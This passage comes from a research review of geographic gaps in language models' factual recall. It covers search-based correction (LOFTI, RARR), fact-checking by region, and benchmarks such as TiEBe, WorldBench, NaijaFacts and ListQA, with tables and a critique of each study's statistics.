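RARR also tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence, which matters more for little-known places. If a model invents a comic series that no web page mentions, RARR finds nothing to contradict the claim and leaves it in the draft.

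### Two versions for LOFTI

In both of LOFTI's systems, Mixtral writes questions about its draft, and the system puts the target location in front of each question before sending it to Bing. For instance, a question about the early career of the Bengali actor Prosenjit Chatterjee starts with "West Bengal:".

Mixtral + RARR then pools all the evidence that conflicts with the text and makes a single edit. Simon and colleagues found that editing after each question, as the original RARR does, made the text longer and disrupted its style. The editing prompt includes an instruction for Mixtral to leave the main entity unchanged.

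Mixtral Revised replaces the editing step. It keeps a passage only if the passage answers the question and shows that the draft got it wrong. Mixtral then receives the reference sentence, the target location and the remaining passages, and writes a new sentence about as long as the reference. The prompt doesn't include the earlier draft.

That prompt contains two worked examples. In one, the reference sentence describes Ford as a multinational car manufacturer headquartered in Dearborn, founded by Henry Ford and incorporated on June 16, 1903. The evidence states that J. R. D. Tata founded Tata Motors and that the company dates from 1945. The model answer describes Tata Motors as a multinational car manufacturer headquartered in Mumbai, founded by J. R. D. Tata and incorporated in 1945. It omits the day and month because the evidence doesn't give them, but it includes Mumbai, which the evidence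 doesn't mention either. The prompt's explanation wrongly says Mumbai came from the evidence. The example therefore shows Mixtral how to omit a missing detail and how to fill one in from memory.

The other example starts from the derailment of 38 cars of a Norfolk Southern freight train carrying hazardous materials in East Palestine, Ohio, on February 3, 2023. The target is Andhra Pradesh, and the evidence describes a collision there between two passenger trains on October 29, 2023, which killed at least 14 people. The model answer takes its date, time, trains and railway line from that accident and drops the 38 cars and the hazardous cargo. The rewritten sentence describes a real event, though a deadly passenger collision is only a loose counterpart to a chemical spill.

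Another LOFTI prompt contains a fictional rewrite of the same sentence, in which 38 cars of a "Vizianagaram freight train" carrying hazardous materials derail in Andhra Pradesh on the same date and at the same time as in Ohio. This prompt instructs GPT-4 on how to grade common questions, and its sample answer gives the fictional accident a score of 1 for naming a train accident. Some of GPT-4's lenient grading may therefore come from its instructions.

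### One band through both systems

The reference sentence for one item describes Avenged Sevenfold, a heavy metal band formed in Huntington Beach, California, in 1999, and names its singer, M. Shadows. The target location is Kolkata. Without search, Mixtral chose Cactus, a real Kolkata band, but gave the wrong founding year, 2006, and listed the wrong four members. One of them, "Sidharth Roy", looks like a garbled version of the singer Sidhartha Ray. The graders accepted the choice of band and failed everything else.

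RARR corrected the year to 1992 but left the wrong members in place. It also added two sentences about the band's influences and professional debut, which the original didn't cover. The rewrite now answered one of the two common questions but still failed on facts. An appendix to the paper shows RARR giving the correct members for this item, which conflicts with the version the graders scored.

Mixtral Revised gave the right year and seven current members, and got full marks. Its sentence still calls Cactus a heavy metal band, like the original, although the text RARR added calls it one of the first professional Bangla rock bands. GPT-4 got full marks without search by choosing a different Kolkata band, Fossils.

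### Better details, similar entities

Human graders scored both systems on the random subset of 250 items. Llama and GPT-4 worked without search.

| System | EC | CQ | FC | FC ÷ EC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Mixtral + RARR | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Mixtral Revised | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

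Simon and colleagues compared each search system with plain Mixtral using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a test for paired scores on the same items. The gains in FC are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for both systems). For EC, p was 0.026 with RARR and 0.001 with Mixtral Revised, and for CQ it was 0.004 and 0.009, respectively. They report no test between the two search systems or against Llama, and with 250 items, the small FC differences among these three systems are weak evidence that any one is better.

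The test results also reveal how often search did harm. An item's FC mark is 0 or 1, so all changes are the same size. In the usual form of the test, which ignores unchanged items, the published statistic W then has a simple form:

W = b(n + 1) / 2

Here n is the number of items whose mark changed and b is the number that got worse. For Mixtral Revised, W is 341 and FC rose by 0.16, which is about 40 items. Only n = 61 and b = 11 fit both figures, so the system fixed 50 sentences and made 11 worse. The same calculation for RARR gives 49 fixed and 16 made worse. For entities, Mixtral Revised fixed 17 and made 2 worse, while RARR fixed 15 and made 4 worse.

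Most of the improvement came from more accurate details. When Mixtral had the right entity, it got every detail right 58% of the time from memory and 77% of the time after regeneration, almost matching GPT-4's 78%. EC rose only from 0.60 to 0.66. If EC had stayed at 0.60, the better details alone would have raised FC to 0.46 (0.60 × 0.77), accounting for about 0.11 of the 0.16 gain.

The remaining gap between Mixtral Revised and GPT-4 comes almost entirely from the choice of entity. If Mixtral Revised had matched GPT-4's EC of 0.81 and kept its own rate of correct details, its FC would have been 0.63, the same as GPT-4's.

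Search did little to improve the choice of entity because it began after Mixtral had chosen one. For Khandra, for example, Mixtral's draft was about Surendra Kumar Singh, a supposed Olympic athlete. Questions about that draft would cover Singh's events and medals, and the results would be unlikely to lead to Neeraj Chopra. A search for Olympic athletes from Khandra would probably lead to him, but neither system searches for candidates before drafting.

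Some questions in LOFTI's prompts describe an entity without naming it, such as a question about which filmmaker directed *Baahubali* and *RRR*. These questions could explain the few entities that search corrected.

### The gap between India and its cities

| System | EC, India | EC, states | EC, cities | FC, India | FC, states | FC, cities | FC gap, India to cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
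| Mixtral | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Mixtral + RARR | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Mixtral Revised | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.05 |

Regeneration widened the FC gap between India and its cities from 0.18 to 0.27. Simon and colleagues describe it as particularly helpful for cities, which did have the larger relative gain: their FC rose by 70% from a very low start, compared with 61% for India. The subset has only about 70 city items, so the widening could be due to chance, and it is safer to conclude only that search didn't close the gap.

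The details of city entities also remained less accurate. After regeneration, Mixtral got every detail right for 78% of its correct entities for India but only 65% of those for cities. GPT-4, working from memory, did so for 76% and 77%. Bing may have returned less usable evidence about local subjects, and Simon and colleagues say that their systems did not always isolate the right evidence.

GPT-4 as a judge missed much of the benefit of search. With RARR, its FC score for Mixtral rose only from 0.44 to 0.47, whereas the human score rose from 0.35 to 0.48. GPT-4's grading prompts don't include the retrieved passages, so it had no access to the evidence behind the corrections.

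Simon and colleagues added search only to Mixtral, so their results don't show how much search would help a model that already chooses entities well.

### Fact-checking claims from six regions

Fact-checking tests can show whether search helps less for some regions than for others. LOFTI can't show this because it has no Western targets. *Global-Liar* uses 600 statements, 100 from each of six regions, half true and half false. The true ones came from leading newspapers in each region, and the false ones came from the fact-checking service of the news agency AFP.

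OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 labelled each statement true, false or unclear, without search. On the 300 statements from before their training cutoff, their accuracy averaged 79% for the Global North and 65% for the Global South. Accuracy on African statements fell from 64% with the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 48% with the June version. The update had made the model more likely to answer "unclear", and across all regions it gave that label to 42 true statements, up from 9.

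In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025) updated the collection and tested three newer models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model judged every statement under three conditions: with the statement alone, with the matching news article or fact-check added, and as an agent that could look up Wikipedia pages in up to 15 steps. An answer of "unclear" counted as wrong.

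| Accuracy (%) | Alone: GPT-4o | Alone: Claude | Alone: Llama | Wikipedia: GPT-4o | Wikipedia: Claude | Wikipedia: Llama | Article supplied: all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 43 | 66 | 67 | 19 | 24 | 58 | 98–99 |
| Latin America | 60 | 82 | 83 | 25 | 40 | 82 | 97–98 |
| Middle East | 63 | 85 | 76 | 26 | 38 | 76 | 98–99 |
| Asia-Pacific | 73 | 87 | 84 | 42 | 46 | 85 | 99–100 |
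| Europe | 76 | 92 | 87 | 33 | 69 | 87 | 98–99 |
| North America | 75 | 97 | 96 | 52 | 74 | 93 | 100 |
| Global North minus Global South (points) | 19.4 | 14.3 | 13.7 | 19.0 | 29.0 | 16.3 | 0.7–2.0 |
| All | 65.0 | 84.8 | 82.2 | 32.8 | 48.5 | 80.2 | 98.7–99.0 |

The models were 14 to 19 points more accurate on the Global North when they saw only the statement, but the difference shrank to two points or less when they were also given the right article. This is a best case because the search has already succeeded, and the reading is easy because the true statements come directly from the articles. Still, the models judged African claims almost as well as American ones once they had the relevant text, so an inability to understand African news can't explain the large gap in the first condition.

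Access to Wikipedia made every model less accurate overall. Coelho and colleagues conclude that it also widened the regional gap. This is clearest for Claude, whose gap grew from 14 to 29 points. Llama's gap grew by less than three points, and GPT-4o's stayed at about 19, although its accuracy on the Global South fell from 55% to 23%.

### Why the Wikipedia agent did worse

GPT-4o and Claude labelled many more of the 600 statements unclear with Wikipedia than without it. GPT-4o's count rose from 184 to 396 and Claude's from 49 to 285. Llama's rose only from 7 to 24, which is why its score barely changed.

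When the models did commit to true or false, they were about as reliable as before:

| Share of true-or-false verdicts that were correct | Statement alone | With Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 84% |

Coelho and colleagues describe GPT-4o and Claude with Wikipedia as worse than random guessing. This is true only because the scoring counts "unclear" as an error, and random guessing never produces that answer. An "unclear" verdict is less useful to a reader than a correct one but less harmful than a wrong one.

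Wikipedia is an awkward source for this task because it seldom records that somebody did not say something, and it leaves out most of what regional newspapers report. One statement attributes remarks about the lifestyle of rich Africans to Vladimir Putin. GPT-4o requested two sections of Putin's page that didn't exist, then retrieved the one on his public image and answered "false". A model that searches Wikipedia for a claim and finds nothing has some reason to answer "unclear", even if it would have guessed correctly from memory.

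Unclear verdicts probably explain much of the drop in Africa, where Claude fell from 66% to 24%, but Coelho and colleagues don't break those verdicts down by region, so the published counts can't confirm this.

### When the right text is hard to find

Other studies also find that models do well once they have the right text. *Information Asymmetry across Language Varieties* (2026) asked models questions based on the Cantonese and Bavarian editions of Wikipedia. They often couldn't recall the local facts but answered well when given the relevant passage. Bavaria is one of the richest parts of Europe, so this pattern isn't limited to poor countries.

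In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), replacing the passages found by a search with the correct ones raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. On a set of climate claims, accuracy was lower with the search results than with no passages at all. An agent that searched repeatedly did better than a single search on one of the two test sets, but on both it remained far less accurate than a system given the correct passages. These tests don't compare regions, but they suggest that improving how models use evidence won't by itself make up for a failed search.

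Open web search can help where a narrower source fails. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash multiple-choice questions about everyday life in ten countries. For Ethiopia, Google search raised accuracy from 60.3% to 74.2%. When asked for the country's most popular sports team, Gemini chose Real Madrid without search, but with search it correctly chose "coffee", meaning the Ethiopian Coffee club.

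A purpose-built collection of cultural texts raised the Ethiopian score only to 62.9%, because it lacked many of the needed facts. About a fifth of the entries in one of its four sources, and about a quarter in another, were about the United States. Some versions of the system using this collection still got the football question right after retrieving only a general text on sport in Ethiopia. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that the text steered the model away from choosing a foreign team. Retrieval may therefore correct a Western default even when it doesn't supply the missing fact.

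Search can also introduce errors. In a separate test, where the correct response was to decline to guess a person's nationality from a stereotype, Gemini picked the stereotyped nationality considerably more often with search than without it.

The Ethiopian club has plenty of coverage online, but for many smaller subjects a search may return nothing useful. Gao and colleagues, whose LocalBench questions cover American counties, note that search engines index county newsletters and local forums inconsistently, and that some answers require combining scattered municipal records. This helps explain why search lowered GPT-4.1's score on LocalBench.

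Even when local coverage exists, a system may not use it. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) compared three search engines with four language models on 1,901 news events in nine countries. For people searching from their own country in its main language, 41.3% of the news outlets the search engines returned were domestic. The share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower for the language models. Domestic outlets made up more than half for every system only in Brazil and Argentina. Their share was generally higher in countries with more registered websites.

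That study didn't check whether the answers were correct, so it can't show that fewer local sources lead to more mistakes. A foreign news agency can report a Peruvian election accurately, but it is much less likely to cover a Peruvian town's council or musicians, which are closer to LOFTI's city items.

Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy with live search in *To Lie or Not to Lie?* They collected true and false claims from fact-checkers in eight regions, including the United States, Nigeria, Nepal and Pakistan, and translated each claim into eight languages. A model turned each claim into a search query, received five web documents and decided whether they supported the claim.

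Accuracy was highest for American claims, especially in English, Arabic and French. For several other regions, the system did best in the local language, such as Nepali for claims about Nepal. That advantage depends on there being enough evidence to retrieve in that language. In Igbo, a Nigerian language with little presence online, accuracy stayed low throughout.

The system also rejected many true claims. Llama 3.3 70B agreed to write articles about nearly all the true claims when asked directly, but about far fewer when it had to find support before writing. Khan and colleagues attribute this to excessive scepticism, as the model tends to treat a claim as false if five documents don't clearly confirm it.

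Systems therefore respond to a lack of evidence in opposite ways. RARR leaves unsupported claims in the text, so fabrications about obscure places remain. The Wikipedia agents often decline to judge such claims, and the system that Khan and colleagues built tends to reject them, even when they are true reports from those places. Changing how a system treats unsupported claims can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other, but it can't supply the missing evidence.

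*AfrIFact* (2026) tests document search, evidence extraction and the final verdict separately, in ten African languages. Separate tests help identify whether a fact-checking system found no document, overlooked the relevant sentence or misread it. These failures need different remedies, but a low score on the final verdict alone can't distinguish between them.

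## Recall of events and national statistics by country

In fact-checking, a model judges a claim it is given. A harder test is to ask the model for the fact itself without supplying documents, so it must answer from parametric knowledge. Most such tests use official statistics or news events, because statistical agencies and Wikipedia editors record these for many countries. The tests also include Western countries, so they can directly measure any gap in recall between Western and other countries.

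### World Bank figures

Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 World Bank figures, such as population, unemployment and carbon dioxide emissions per person. Each figure covered about 200 countries, which made 2,225 questions per model. They scored each answer by its relative error:

error = |a − b| / max(a, b)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the World Bank's figure. An exact answer scores 0. If b is 100, answers of 50 and 200 both score 0.5.

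The average error was 0.32 for North America and for Europe and Central Asia, but 0.46 for Sub-Saharan Africa. It rose from 0.35 for high-income countries to 0.48 for low-income ones. All 20 models had regional gaps. Only one model, made by Cohere, was tested both with and without web search. Web search cut its error from 0.42 to 0.23 and its gap between income groups from 0.15 to 0.02.

Even though every country got the same questions, they weren't equally hard. Nearly everyone in a rich country has electricity, so a model that always answers 100% will be right about rich countries without knowing anything about them. The error formula also punishes small slips on small numbers. A country that emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person, as some of the poorest do, gives an error of 0.5 if the model answers 0.2, while the same slip would hardly register for the United States. Emissions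 were among the three figures that Moayeri and colleagues identify as driving the gaps. (Maternal mortality works the other way, since the small numbers belong to rich countries.)

### Turning Wikipedia's yearly pages into questions

*TiEBe* (Timely Events Benchmark; Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models recall events. It draws on Wikipedia pages such as "2021 in China", which list a country's notable events for one year, usually with links to news reports. The benchmark covers 22 countries and a "World" group of global events over ten years from 2015.

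The pages listed 21,087 events with 26,694 links. Many links were dead or mistyped, or led to sites that block automated downloads, so the researchers recovered 20,575 documents. A language model then wrote a question and answer from an event, its date and the text of a news report. The researchers prompted it to write in English whatever the language of the report, to avoid facts that keep changing, such as a current death toll, and to prefer the main point of a story to its fine details.

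This produced 17,370 English questions. The researchers also tested a local language for 16 countries, and translating the questions about those countries added another 6,076. About a quarter of the 23,446 questions therefore repeat the same facts in another language.

Nine models answered the questions without seeing the reports. They included OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large from France, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 from China and Sabiá-3 from Maritaca AI, a Brazilian company where several of the researchers work. The prompt named the country, so TiEBe tests for missing facts rather than Western defaults. An LLM judge marked each answer correct or incorrect against the expected one, and refusals counted as incorrect.

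Because the judge has the expected answer, it avoids the problem GPT-4 had with LOFTI's invented bands. However, the accuracy of the expected answer depends on the model that extracted it from the report.

### The gap to the United States

Twelve of the other 21 countries trailed the United States by at least 20 percentage points, and the largest gap was 41 points. Timing explains some of this, because a model can't recall events that happened after its training data ends and so scores worse on countries with many recent events in the set. When Almeida and colleagues kept only events from before 2023, nine countries still trailed by at least 20 points.

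A first version of the benchmark, from January 2025, covered five countries and tested five older models. Its scores show how uneven the pattern is among the countries behind the United States:

| Accuracy (%) | United States | Portugal | China | Brazil | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70 | 56 | 48 | 55 | 39 |
| Mistral Large | 64 | 46 | 42 | 41 | 32 |
| Qwen2 | 58 | 34 | 43 | 34 | 29 |
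| Llama 3 70B | 57 | 38 | 37 | 35 | 22 |
| Sabiá-3 | 56 | 35 | 38 | 37 | 22 |
| Average | 61 | 42 | 41 | 40 | 29 |

France came last for every model, probably because the French questions were harder. France is rich, Western and heavily documented, so it seems unlikely that models know less about it than about Portugal.

### Whether the questions were equally hard

The first version had one question per American event but about three per event for the other countries, and a third question about the same news report is likely to concern a smaller detail. The current version removes this imbalance by using one question per event for every country.

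The questions were not matched for difficulty in either version. One American sample question asks what position Cedric Richmond held before his resignation led to a special election in Louisiana's 2nd Congressional District. The wording nearly gives away the answer, which is that he represented that district in Congress. A Brazilian sample question asks who won re-election as president of the Chamber of Deputies in February 2019, and its wording gives no clue that the answer is Rodrigo Maia.

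The choice of events, however, may make the measured gap smaller than the true one. The American pages list 3,843 events over ten years, about one a day, while those for Papua New Guinea list 65. The shorter list probably includes only the biggest stories and the American one includes minor ones too, so the American questions would be about more obscure events on average.

The samples for some countries are also small. Papua New Guinea has 59 English questions, Colombia 115 and Argentina 135, compared with 3,228 for the United States. For a model that gets half of them right, the margin of error is about 13 points for Papua New Guinea and under 2 for the United States. A gap of 41 points is far too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of countries with few questions is unreliable.

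Britain and the United States supply 43% of the English questions, while the three African countries in the benchmark (Nigeria, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo) supply 3%. Wikipedia's yearly pages list too few events for most other African countries for Almeida and colleagues to have built a useful set of questions about them. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the countries that models probably know least about.

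### The same questions about Nigeria, Britain and the United States

Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, come closer to a matched comparison. Native speakers and statistics experts at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions, mostly about population and health statistics, such as the national fertility rate. The researchers asked them about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, using a close substitute where a question didn't carry over naturally. Each question exists in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria. These are the average scores of eight models, by the language of the question:

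| Accuracy (%) on | English | Nigerian Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 | 33.5 | 26.6 |
| United Kingdom | 49.2 | 44.9 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 |
| Nigeria | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 11.2 |

In English, models were about 30 percentage points less accurate on Nigeria than on the other two countries. The gap was wider for the three strongest models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, which scored 28–29% on Nigeria and 66–79% on the other two.

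Asking the same question about each country doesn't completely rule out difficulty as an explanation, though Afolabi and colleagues argue that it does. Eight of the British answers and nine of the American ones come from international monitoring of water and sanitation, where a rich country's figure is often close to 100% and easy to guess. But even if models guessed all of these correctly, that would account for at most 9 of the 30 points.

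The difference in sources is a more serious problem. A single 2025 report on a 2024 survey supplies 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers, while the British and American answers come from a wider range of releases. Some models may have had little exposure to the Nigerian report during training. The researchers reply that accuracy was barely higher on questions from the 2006 Nigerian census (9.2%) than on those from the 2024 survey (8.6%). But only three questions draw on the census, so the comparison can't establish whether limited exposure lowered accuracy on the survey questions.

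Claude Opus 5 also answered a larger set of 6,689 English questions covering all 54 African countries. It got 97.7% right on politics and 95.8% on culture, but only 26.0% on official statistics. The political and cultural questions concern prominent facts such as capitals, leaders and landmarks. This set has no Western version, but a Western country could beat the African average on politics and culture by only two to four points. The size of the regional gap therefore depends heavily on which facts a researcher chooses.

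The difficulty with statistics is partly general, since models also did much worse on numbers than on other questions about American counties in LocalBench.

### Wealth, schooling and population

Almeida and colleagues compared each country's accuracy on events before 2023 with four figures from 2015: GDP, population, average years of schooling and the Human Development Index (HDI), a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. One of their measures was Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the countries twice, for example by GDP and by accuracy, and compares the two orders. If no countries tie, it is

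ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a country's two ranks and n is the number of countries. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1 and unrelated orders give a value near 0.

Accuracy correlated with GDP at 0.73 for English questions and 0.77 for questions in each country's own language. Schooling and HDI also correlated with accuracy, but population hardly did. With 22 countries, a correlation of 0.73 could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.4 to 0.9, so the difference between the two GDP correlations means little.

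The researchers conclude that models favor wealthier nations, but their GDP figures are national totals, which put India ahead of Canada. Total GDP is population multiplied by GDP per person. Since accuracy hardly tracks population, GDP per person, or something correlated with it, probably accounts for much of the link between total GDP and accuracy.

The number of events Wikipedia lists for a country also correlates with its GDP. The correlation is 0.61 when the same 22 countries are ranked by the number of events on their yearly pages. This is far from perfect, since New Zealand has 961 listed events and Germany 374, but it means that the number of events available for the test is related to a country's wealth.

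Moayeri and colleagues found much weaker relationships in WorldBench. The correlation with error was −0.40 for output per worker, −0.19 for total GDP and −0.14 for population, where a negative number means that error falls as the figure rises. These correlations are weaker partly because they were calculated separately for each model and statistic and then averaged, so random errors on single questions weakened the result. Moayeri and colleagues also used Pearson's correlation, which works with the raw numbers and lets a few very large economies dominate the GDP result. Population was a poor predictor in both studies.

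A country's income also predicts how accurately models estimate its public opinion. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), GDP per person explained 11–27% of the variation in error between countries, depending on the model, and the share of people using the internet explained 8–24%.

Correlations between model accuracy and national development can reflect differences in how hard each country's questions are. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) tested four models' estimates of norms in 150 everyday situations and found that errors fell as HDI rose, with correlations between −0.52 and −0.77. But the more developed societies also had more typical norms and larger differences between situations, which made their norms easier to estimate. Adjusting for this removed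 most of the relationship with development, and in some cases all of it. No one has made a comparable adjustment for the difficulty of TiEBe's questions.

Wealth also seems to matter less within Africa. On Afolabi and colleagues' questions about 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 scored 29.4% on Seychelles, the continent's richest country per person, but 54.0% on Uganda and 52.8% on Guinea, which are both poor. Each score has a margin of error of about 9 points, so these differences are not due to chance. Seychelles has only about 100,000 people, and population may matter more for a country that small than among TiEBe's 22 countries, the smallest of which has 4.6 million.

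### Asking in the local language

Asking questions in English could disadvantage countries whose news is mostly in other languages. In most of the languages Almeida and colleagues tried, models did about as well as in English. But accuracy dropped sharply for questions about Ethiopia asked in Amharic and questions about Papua New Guinea asked in Tok Pisin.

A speaker of Amharic gets worse answers about Ethiopia by asking in Amharic. Some of this drop could come from the test, since the language model DeepSeek-V3 translated the questions and may have done so badly for languages with little written material online. The drop also helps explain why the correlation with GDP was slightly higher in local languages, because Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea are among the three smallest economies in the set.

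Poor machine translation can't explain the similar drops in NaijaFacts, because native speakers wrote its questions. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered accuracy by 9 points on questions about Nigeria and by 22 to 24 points on questions about the United Kingdom and the United States. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the switch lowers accuracy most on countries that models know more about. But the relative losses were almost the same, with correct answers falling by 44% for Nigeria, 44% for the United Kingdom and 47% for the United States. Language and country therefore seem to affect accuracy separately, and a Nigerian who asks about Nigeria in Yorùbá gets less accurate answers for both reasons.

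The researchers also asked the Nigerian questions in the four local languages but requested answers in English. Average accuracy changed by less than two points in each language. This shows that models weren't simply failing to express a known answer in Yorùbá. But a model may store a fact that it can't produce from a question in any language, so the result doesn't show that the fact was missing from the model, as the researchers claim it does.

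### Whether models know their own countries better

If the gaps came from developers' choice of training data, a Brazilian model should do relatively well on questions about Brazil. The first version of TiEBe weakly supports this. Llama 3 is a useful baseline because its overall score (51%) was close to those of Sabiá-3 (50%) and Qwen2 (52%).

Sabiá-3, which Maritaca trained mainly on Portuguese text from Brazil, beat Llama 3 by two points on Brazilian events and lost by one on American events. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Qwen2 beat Llama 3 by six points on China but also by seven on France, so its lead on China does not suggest a home advantage. Mistral Large beat Llama 3 on every country, by ten points on France and by five to eight on the others.

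General ability mattered far more than specialization in a country's language. GPT-4o answered 55% of the Brazilian questions correctly, compared with 37% for Sabiá-3, and it also led on the questions about China and France. Almeida and colleagues also conclude that specialization didn't make up for the difference in general ability.

Afolabi and colleagues found no consistent home advantage among three newer American models. The models scored 1 point higher, 8 points lower and 7 points higher on the United States than on the United Kingdom. This is a limited test, because English-language text covers both countries very thoroughly whoever trains the model.

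They also tested two small models adapted to African languages and concluded that such adaptation doesn't supply knowledge of Nigeria. But they didn't test the original Llama 3 8B, from which both models derive, so they couldn't measure what adaptation changed. It may have helped, because one of the two models, N-ATLaS, averaged 9.2% across the four Nigerian languages. Qwen3, which is about 30 times its size, had the same average, and Mistral Large 3, which is over 80 times its size, averaged 6.2%.

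### Lists of facts and the case of South America

*ListQA*, published in October 2026, tests recall in 34 recent models with questions that each have three to ten correct answers. One question asks which films won South Africa's Silwerskerm Award for best feature between 2017 and 2022. One model named three of the four winners and added *Wonderlus*, which didn't win in those years.

The score combines two shares. Precision (P) is the share of the model's items that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the correct items that the model found:

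F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For the film question, precision and recall are both 3/4, so F1 is 0.75. An LLM judge checks each item against the correct list, and its scores correlate with human scores at 0.965.

Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 had the highest average F1 at 36.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 35.0%. With reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 60.7%. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 the Wikipedia page that contained the answer raised its score from 34.6% to 84.7%, so most of its errors came from failing to recall the facts rather than failing to arrange them in a list.

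The low scores for Africa and Asia and the high one for South America, which for most models was the best outside the United States, don't fit a simple division between the West and the rest. However, the way the researchers built the dataset limits what the regional scores can show:

| Region | Questions | Where most of them come from |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 7,049 (78%) | The United States alone |
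| Africa | 285 (3%) | South Africa and Egypt, 120 each |
| South America | 180 (2%) | Brazil, 120 |

The North American score covers only the United States, since the country list has no entries for Canada or Mexico. Nigeria, with more than 200 million people, has three questions. Africa's share of the questions is so small that if a model's average F1 on the continent fell from 30% to zero, its overall score would drop by only about one point.

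South America's score comes mostly from Brazil, and its margin of error could be as much as 7 points. Brazil did much worse in the first version of TiEBe, where it trailed the United States by an average of 21 points. The two studies tested different models and used different kinds of questions. *ListQA* covers well-known subjects that have tables on Wikipedia, while TiEBe covers whatever events were listed on Wikipedia's yearly pages. A model can do well on a country's most popular subjects and still do poorly on its daily news.

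Differences in topic could also affect the regional scores, which don't adjust for them. All the models did best on travel questions and worst on lifestyle questions. *ListQA* also cautions that all its questions are in English, while many facts about other regions appear mainly in local languages. That should lower scores for South America too, since most local sources there are in Spanish or Portuguese, but the models did well on questions about it.

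Asia's low score is equally hard to explain by income alone, because two rich countries, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, supply 240 of the 653 Asian questions. Separate scores for Japan, India and Indonesia would show whether the poorer countries lower the average or models do badly on Asia as a whole.

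## Recall of people, companies and other named entities by region

Named entities are harder to compare fairly across regions than statistics such as population and birth rate, where researchers can ask a model the same question about every country. Each country has its own singers, companies and monuments, and some are much better known than others, so a gap between regions may only reflect the fame of the entities that researchers picked.

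### Guessing a hidden person or thing

Lalai and colleagues tested recall by having two copies of the same model play Twenty Questions. One copy, the judge, receives the name of a person or thing and answers yes, no or maybe. The other, the guesser, asks questions until it names the entity, gives up or runs out of turns. The instructions don't mention a country, so the guesser has to find the entity's origin by asking.

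The dataset contains 24,049 people and 8,375 things, such as foods, animals, landmarks and universities, all with pages on English Wikipedia. The researchers asked every model which country each entity was most strongly associated with, and kept the roughly 88% of entities on which the models agreed. They compared groups of countries using the ten most-viewed people and ten most-viewed things from each of 172 countries. Each model played once with a limit of 20 questions and once with a limit of 150.

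| Success rate (%) | North | South | West | East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 20 questions: GPT-4o-mini | 20.9 | 7.5 | 17.0 | 7.0 |
| People, 20 questions: Llama 3.3 70B | 21.7 | 4.7 | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| People, 20 questions: Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.9 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 10.6 |
| People, 150 questions: GPT-4o-mini | 63.9 | 53.8 | 62.0 | 53.0 |
| People, 150 questions: Llama 3.3 70B | 63.9 | 39.6 | 52.6 | 40.6 |
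| People, 150 questions: Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.6 | 83.9 | 77.8 | 70.2 |
| Things, 150 questions: GPT-4o-mini | 38.3 | 31.0 | 36.0 | 31.0 |
| Things, 150 questions: Llama 3.3 70B | 35.0 | 17.7 | 32.1 | 17.3 |
| Things, 150 questions: Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.1 | 35.7 | 45.8 | 35.3 |

Gemini's 12-point lead for Southern people in the longer game is probably a misprint. The printed North and South figures give Gemini an average of about 82% over all countries, but the West and East figures for the same games give about 72%. Swapping the North and South figures lowers the first average to 73% and also matches the paper's text.

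With 20 questions, the models identified people from the North about three to five times as often as people from the South. Things were harder for every model, and the North led there too, with 12.0% against 3.6% for Gemini. (In LOFTI, by contrast, people were harder than buildings and companies.)

### Slow to find or missing altogether

Many of the failures in the short game come from the order of the questions. In one game, the target was A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, the scientist and poet who became India's president. The guesser asked whether the poet was American, British, French or Latin American before it tried Asia, and then tried Japan before India. By question 18 it had guessed Rabindranath Tagore and Rumi. Starting with the United States is reasonable if most celebrities in the training text are American, but it uses up turns when the target comes from elsewhere.

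Lalai and colleagues also ran the game on the 100 most-viewed people and things from each continent. These are averages over four models, including the older Gemini 1.5 Flash:

| Success rate (%) | Africa | Asia | Australia | Europe | North America | South America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 20 questions | 21.3 | 26.5 | 20.8 | 43.8 | 45.0 | 24.8 |
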